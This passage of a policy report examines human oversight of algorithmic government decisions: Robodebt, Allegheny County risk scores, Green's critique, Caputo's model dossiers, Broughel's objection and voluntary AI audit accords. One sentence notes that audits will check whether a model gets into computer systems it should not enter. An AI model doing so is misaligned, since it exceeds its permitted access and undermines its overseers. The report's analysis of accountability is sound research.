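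The best evidence in favour of overseers comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and a computer model gives them a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things the score left out. The Dutch officials who checked high-risk files had no such advantage over the model, and Jeffrey Stephan did not even read the sworn statements he signed for GMAC.

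Experiments probably make human oversight look better than it is in one respect. Participants know they are being studied, and they review a few cases in which mistakes are common. An official, by contrast, may approve hundreds of correct decisions before she sees a wrong one, while a manager counts how many she finishes. However, she knows the job, unlike a volunteer playing a judge.

### Ben Green's objection

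Requiring human oversight can do harm if overseers miss most errors, according to the American scholar Ben Green. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. It argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. A government that wants to use a controversial algorithm can promise that a person will make the final decision, and critics are then less likely to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the person who approved the decision.

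Robodebt fits this only partly. The department saved money by removing compliance officers from the process, though they had checked files and contacted employers and were better at the work than the program. Requiring an officer to approve each debt might have stopped many false ones. But the Ombudsman's report did what Green fears. It was a human check from outside the department that failed, and ministers then used it for two years to defend the scheme.

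Green's argument depends on how often overseers fail, and the evidence from Allegheny County suggests that this varies a great deal with what they know and how much time they have. His argument is strongest where overseers have only the machine's output to go on. Green would still let agencies rely on human oversight, but only after they show that the particular form they use works. Hardly any agencies had to show this when he was writing.

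### How fast government use is growing

Sill (2026) points out in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* that AI can speed up agencies' routine work and leave staff more time for complicated cases, though the same system could wrongly flag an application and delay someone's benefits.

The US government's public inventory of its agencies' uses of AI now lists 3,611, up from roughly 2,100 in the 2024 edition. Agencies class 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, which broadly means that the AI's output is a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that uses of generative AI (systems that write text or make images) at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

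These figures show the direction of change more reliably than its scale. A chatbot for ten thousand employees and a small pilot each count as one use, and agencies may have got better at reporting. The inventory also leaves out intelligence work and informal use. In Tasmania, The Point reports, officials deemed a hotel developer's job figures "reasonable" after consulting Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Someone who objected to the hotel would have had trouble finding out what Copilot had based its answer on, and the officials might have had the same trouble.

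Some governments also use AI to write laws and regulations. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed a law on water meters and learned only afterwards, from the councillor responsible, that ChatGPT had drafted it. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its national laws. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that President Trump's cost-cutting team had built an AI tool to pick out federal regulations for repeal, and that the housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

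Faster drafting could help agencies that spend years on a rule, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with its limit on airborne particles. But if Rosa is right that machines do little to speed up public deliberation, people who want to object will become the slow part of the process, and officials may be tempted to give them less time. People could also use AI to read the drafts, which would help most if they already knew that a rule affected them.

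### Law that people cannot follow

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers what could happen if AI systems much more capable than people took over more of this work. Rules might change so fast that nobody knew what the law was on a given day. Judgments might rest on reasoning that people could not follow. An AI system might set standards that only another AI system could meet, such as guarding against an enormous number of risks at once. Or it might adjust the rules to each situation as it arose, leaving no general, public rule to look up.

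Each of these would damage a different part of understanding as this report defines it. If a person cannot find out the current rule, she does not know what applies to her. Someone who reads a clear judgment but cannot follow its reasoning may know the rule without understanding why she lost. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar fear in their account of gradual disempowerment.

Kolt also expects AI to change enforcement, arguing that a government could use it to detect and punish almost every breach, including those by people who break an unjust law in order to challenge it. Agencies have never had enough staff to pursue every small breach, so they have concentrated on the serious ones. Robodebt partly showed what happens when staffing no longer limits enforcement. Human Services had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment, and in September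 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week.

There is little evidence yet that AI is making law unintelligible, and Kolt presents much of this as a possibility. Kolt also concedes that AI might make law more consistent and so easier to predict. The mistakes so far have been more ordinary. In October 2025, two US federal judges admitted that their offices had used AI to prepare rulings that contained serious errors. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors because they could read the rulings and check them against the record.

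Researchers could find out whether that is changing by giving lawyers some rules drafted by people and some drafted by AI, asking how each applies to the same invented cases, and recording how often the lawyers agree with one another. If agreement fell as AI did more of the drafting, the result would be the first measurement of the problem Kolt worries about.

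## Which safeguards worked, and which could carry over to AI

Colleen Taylor in Queensland and Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands worked out what their departments were doing wrong, but their superiors ignored them. Judge Keith Long in Massachusetts noticed that a bank had obtained its transfer papers fourteen months after its auction, and he could refuse to confirm the sale. Similarly, some of the safeguards in the table gave people knowledge, others gave someone the power to refuse, and few did both.

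| Safeguard | What it did | Evidence that it worked | Years from grievance to remedy | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectors, Britain | Entered mills, questioned people on oath, reported in public | Parliament tightened the law after their reports | 12 (1832–1844) | Public pay and a right of entry |
| Unions, Britain | Compared pay and kept price tables | Paisley's magistrates praised one table, but Parliament refused a wage law | No wage law in 27 years (1808–1835) | Employers who kept to the table |
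| Press, Netherlands | Connected families' separate cases | The highest court changed its reading of the law and the cabinet resigned | 5 (2014–2019) | A lawyer with documents and allies in parliament |
| Simpler disclosure, US | Put a loan's main costs on one page | Correct answers rose from 61% to 80% in an experiment | 19 (1996–2015) | Borrowers who read the form |
| Courts that made lenders prove their right to foreclose, US | Cancelled sales by lenders without proof | Two families' auctions were void | 3½ (2007–2011) | A judge who checked undefended cases |
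| Staged change, China | Kept old prices for old deliveries and freed the rest | Prices rose by under 20% in the worst year of the 1980s, against 2,500% in Russia in 1992 | No remedy to date | Officials who enforced the plan honestly |

The years are approximate because they depend on where one starts counting. Children had worked long hours in mills for decades before Sadler's committee met in 1832. The Dutch row may also overstate the press's role, since the parents' lawyer had been fighting for years before most reporters took an interest, and nobody can say how much the coverage influenced the court.

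An overseer needs its own access to the evidence. Factory inspectors and Australia's Ombudsman both checked an institution from outside, with very different results. The inspectors could enter the mills and see for themselves, while the Ombudsman's office relied on officials, one of whom misled it.

Who bears the burden of proof also matters. The Massachusetts court put it on the bank, while subpostmasters had to disprove the Horizon software's figures and Australians had to disprove their Robodebt bills. It seems fairer, and usually cheaper, to put the burden on whoever keeps the records. But some valid claims will then fail because of bad paperwork. The rule also does little for people who never go to court, unless a judge checks undefended cases as Long did.

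### China's two prices

Staged change, unlike most of the other safeguards, is meant to prevent harm rather than repair it. The best-known example is the *dual-track* price system China introduced in the mid-1980s. State firms still had to deliver fixed quantities at fixed prices, but they could sell anything extra at market prices.

Suppose a mine owes a power station 100 tonnes of coal at 50 yuan a tonne, and coal would sell for 100 yuan a tonne on an open market. If the government freed all prices overnight, as Russia did with most prices in 1992, the power station would pay 10,000 yuan instead of 5,000. Under the dual-track system, the power station still pays 5,000, and the mine can sell any extra coal at the market price. It digs another 20 tonnes, sells them for 2,000 yuan and has a reason to dig more. The mine and its new customers gain, and the power station loses nothing.

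In *Reform without Losers*, Lau, Qian and Roland interpret the old deliveries as a hidden payment to those who would otherwise have lost from reform. The government has to enforce these deliveries, or the mine will also sell the coal it owes the power station at the market price.

The result also depends on surprise. *Dual Track Liberalization* (Che and Facchini, 2004) shows that the reform can create losers if people expect it, because they shift their purchases or sales to profit from the change. For example, a mine that expects higher prices next year may hold coal back this year. A similar problem arose in China in 1988, when news got out that the leadership planned to free most of the remaining prices. Shoppers rushed to buy goods, inflation worsened, and the government shelved the plan. Early notice gives citizens time to learn a new rule, but it also lets them and better-placed people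 act on it before it takes effect.

Firms gained most directly, since the two prices applied mainly to materials such as steel and coal. Citizens also benefited, because farmers could sell surplus grain at better prices and townspeople could still buy a cheap ration. China avoided price rises on the scale of Russia's in 1992, but its economy and government differed from Russia's in many ways, so the dual-track system does not fully explain the difference.

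But the gap between the prices also encouraged corruption. To use invented steel prices, an official who obtained 100 tonnes at a plan price of 600 yuan a tonne and resold it at 1,200 would have made 60,000 yuan, about 35 years of average urban pay in 1988. People understood this well enough to have a name for the profiteers. Anger about corruption and inflation helped cause the protests of 1989, which the government crushed by force. The system seems to have protected citizens' living standards for a while, but it gave them no way to challenge the people who abused it.

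An agency could introduce AI in stages by running it alongside the old procedure and using the old result until the two agreed. Such a trial protects people only if somebody can stop the project when the results are bad. Australia's Human Services department compared averaged debts with its staff's own calculations, found that about 95% differed, and went ahead anyway.

### A file on every system

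Caputo wants to give judges that power over American agencies without asking them to become computer scientists. When an official makes a decision, a court can read the evidence and the stated reasons. The reasons for a modern AI system's decision, if they exist at all, lie in patterns of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. He therefore proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for each system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. Among other things, it would record:

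- what the system decides, whether a person reviews the results, and how reviewers use their discretion in practice
- what data the system learned from, and what is missing from them
- how often it is wrong, including for particular groups of people
- how testers tried to make it fail, and why the agency went ahead if it could not fix what they found
- what has changed since the last version, and which official is responsible

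A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more of this than one that sorts the post. An honest dossier on Robodebt would have included the 95% figure. But officials who removed the word "averaging" from a proposal to ministers might have left that figure out too, so somebody else has to check the dossier. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies with outside government auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the systems with the highest stakes.

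Caputo would also require an agency to take new procedural steps when a model changes materially, because retraining a model can change the rule people live under without changing the text of the regulation. Suppose a disability system that relied mostly on work history starts to rely on medical evidence. It may approve as many people as before, but applicants who collected old employment records now have the wrong papers. Caputo would count a change as material if it substantially altered who succeeds, which factors matter, how particular groups fare or how the system is built. The agency would then have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. If the change in effect rewrote the rule, the agency would have to follow the usual process for amending it.

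Agencies can also change a rule in practice without altering a model. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* describes mandatory software that structures how officials reason about a case. If the screens leave out a line of reasoning that the law allows, a court has no basis for asking why the official did not use it. Caputo's rule would be more useful if it clearly covered the whole system, including the forms and menus staff must use.

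Finally, he proposes that judges defer to agencies that have audited their systems. If an agency kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored the system, and got independent confirmation that it met the standards, a court would presume that the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not just by arguing that AI is untrustworthy. Agencies would have a reason to pay for good audits, since judges would be more sceptical of those without one.

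This puts some of the burden of proof back on the citizen, much as the English presumption about computers did, but the challenger could read the dossier, whereas subpostmasters had trouble getting the evidence. If the company that built the system claimed the details were trade secrets, Caputo would let the court show them confidentially to the challenger's experts. Most people who have lost a benefit do not have experts, so they would still need a legal aid group or an ombudsman to bring the case.

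His proposals for checking human reviewers are simpler and could start sooner. An agency can measure how fast reviewers approve the system's recommendations and how often they reject them. Such a check would have flagged Jeffrey Stephan, who spent a little over a minute per document, in his first week. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may be careless or the system may be good. Agencies could find out which by including a few cases with known errors, as researchers do in experiments.

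Caputo accepts that his proposal could become another layer of paperwork. He argues that an audit, once designed, can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. By his own test, the proposal fails if a system ten times as complex costs ten times as much to audit. Nobody can run that test until some agencies have tried the proposal.

### Better reasons or better decisions

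Agencies might produce all these documents and carry on as before. The economist James Broughel makes this objection in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026). He was responding to Caputo's prediction that AI could improve bureaucracy, but the objection applies equally well to the dossier. In Broughel's view, Caputo explains what AI would let agencies do but leaves out what their officials want. Broughel argues that the public sees a formal process while the real decision mostly happens elsewhere. If so, an agency with better tools will write more convincing justifications for whatever it had already decided.

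Broughel also expects AI to damage public commenting, one way outsiders now influence rules. American agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules, and in a Government Accountability Office survey he cites, nearly all of 52 agency offices said comments had led to some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so an agency could assume that whoever sent one had something at stake. AI makes such comments almost free. Even in 2017, before AI could do this, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on an internet rule were fake, according to New York's attorney general. An agency that cannot tell real comments from fake ones may discount them all, and then people with useful knowledge will stop writing. British petitioners had a milder version of this problem in the 1830s.

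In a note published with the essay, Caputo agrees that agencies might stage "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could change what agencies want. If Congress, the courts and the public used AI to examine decisions directly, an agency would find it harder to satisfy them with a good story. He calls it an open question whether people will use AI this way.

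Robodebt partly supports both views. Better detection would not have been enough, since the department kept averaging incomes after hundreds of tribunal rulings against it. But those rulings were not public. If they had been, a journalist with an AI model might have found the pattern in an afternoon, and ministers would have had to answer for it. Caputo's reply is strongest where the records are open and somebody with power fears embarrassment. Broughel's own remedy, making agencies accountable for results, would help where nobody in power has that fear.

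If some agencies adopted audited dossiers before others, their results could help test Caputo's argument against Broughel's. The evidence would support Caputo if the early adopters began to correct more of their wrong decisions, and Broughel if they only won more lawsuits.

### Rules that stay put

Even an honest agency can confuse people by changing its system too often. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people cannot learn how a system governs them if its terms and categories keep changing. The paper recommends a plain-language rulebook kept in the same place, with a log of changes, advance notice of important ones, and a guide that matches old categories to new ones.

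The evidence from Eastern Europe supports this. Hungarians, whose main parties mostly survived, learned to stop wasting votes much faster than Russians did, and even East Germans needed years to adjust to a settled system. AI companies release new models several times a year. If an agency adopted each one and let its decisions change with the model, people would have only months to learn each version of the rule.

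An agency could keep its rule stable while updating its software. It could publish a few dozen invented cases with their results, such as a woman who works from July to December and claims benefit from January, and test every new version on them before using it. As long as the results stayed the same, what people had learned would still be true. Caputo suggests rerunning a fixed set of cases to detect changes in a model's reasoning, and publishing the cases would also let claimants learn from them. The agency should keep some other cases private, because a system could get the published ones right and the rest wrong.

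Keeping a rule stable does not help if the rule is bad. Australia used averaging for years even though it was unlawful. Time does not always make things clearer either. European savings products, for example, became more complicated as the market matured.

Abiri is concerned with legitimacy, people's belief that those in power have a right to that power, which is different from what this report calls understanding. The paper cites a study in which Chinese respondents saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate simply because they took legal form. A neat rulebook could therefore persuade people to accept a system they cannot challenge, a risk Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing". Abiri also wants an impartial review of decisions, with published deadlines and the power to correct both the result and the rule.

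### Auditors hired by the companies

Many agencies get their AI from a few large companies, so who checks those companies also matters. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

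These dates implement an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord provides for no public authority to receive the audits or punish a company. By contrast, Britain's factory inspectors worked for the state, and Parliament published their reports. Anthony Hazell, the auditor who challenged Hammersmith's swaps, could take the council to court. The new auditors will depend on their clients for their fees, as the ratings agencies did before 2008.

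Britain's four factory inspectors were also an unimpressive start, but Parliament strengthened the law after their reports. The AI auditors could have a similar effect if they publish their findings. But they will monitor the safety of models, for instance whether a model gets into computer systems it should not enter. That would tell a benefit claimant little about her own case, because an agency can use a safe model to apply an unlawful rule.

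### Where the comparison with the past breaks down

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees many parallels between AI and industrialization. Factories and long supply chains separated people from the harm their purchases caused, and AI can similarly blur who is responsible for a decision. Makrehchi also argues that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier technological upheaval. That is mildly reassuring, but governance can come too late for the people who live through the change. Most of the handloom weavers who petitioned in 1808 probably died before Britain had effective unions or a minimum wage.

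AI has one large advantage over earlier technologies. Unlike the *Northern Star*, which printed the same page for every reader, an AI model can read a borrower's own contract, explain it in her language and answer her questions. It could also compare the dates on thousands of mortgage transfers, which few borrowers could afford to hire a lawyer to do. Thomas Cox estimated that few Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it, so even mediocre help, if available to everyone, might have changed many cases. Caputo wants agencies to use AI to explain each refusal, say what further evidence would help and guide people through an appeal.

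But the explanation may be wrong or leave out the real reason for the decision. An agency could also design its assistant to discourage appeals, and a claimant who trusted it would be like a borrower who trusts a friendly loan officer. She would be safer with an assistant that worked for her, as a union works for its members, though she might struggle to tell whether it did. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) warns that even professionals who use AI for governance may be unable to tell. Richer people and companies will also have better assistants, but Caputo expects ordinary people to gain more because they start with so little help.

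AI could also weaken protest by making the protesters' work unnecessary, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, notes that dictators have always depended on police, censors and clerks whom they could not fully trust. AI could help a dictator watch these people more closely or replace them. Gunitsky's title suggests that this will be harder than dictators hope, and he opens with a fable about a robot king who merges with his whole capital and is then betrayed by his own dreams. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could make a government too strong for its citizens, but could also make private groups so capable that the government loses its authority.

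Democracies also depend on the people who carry out orders. Taylor and Palmen could spot what was wrong because they worked inside the system, and their warnings later helped show that their superiors had known. If software does these jobs, there may be nobody inside to give such warnings. An AI system could in principle report problems itself, but the agency would decide whom it could tell.

Courts, inspectors and public records should carry over to AI better than strikes. Unions need employers to depend on their members, but the borrowers in Massachusetts and Poland won without such leverage because courts applied the law and the banks obeyed. This will hold only if governments keep obeying judges when they no longer need their citizens' cooperation, and the past cases offer no evidence about that.

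Speed may be the hardest difference to deal with. Makrehchi proposes watching whether law, schools and labour markets adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. Robodebt gives some idea of the second possibility. Human Services went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week, so an error in every file would reach 100,000 people in five weeks instead of five years. The Australian and Dutch remedies each took about five years.

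Computers could speed up remedies just as much, since a program that has made the same mistake in 100,000 cases can usually recalculate them all. Most of the delay comes from getting somebody to admit the mistake. Agencies could make the problem visible by publishing how long appeals take and how long each version of a system stays in use. If appeals take two years and the system changes every six months, a claimant who wins will have overturned a rule the agency replaced three versions ago.
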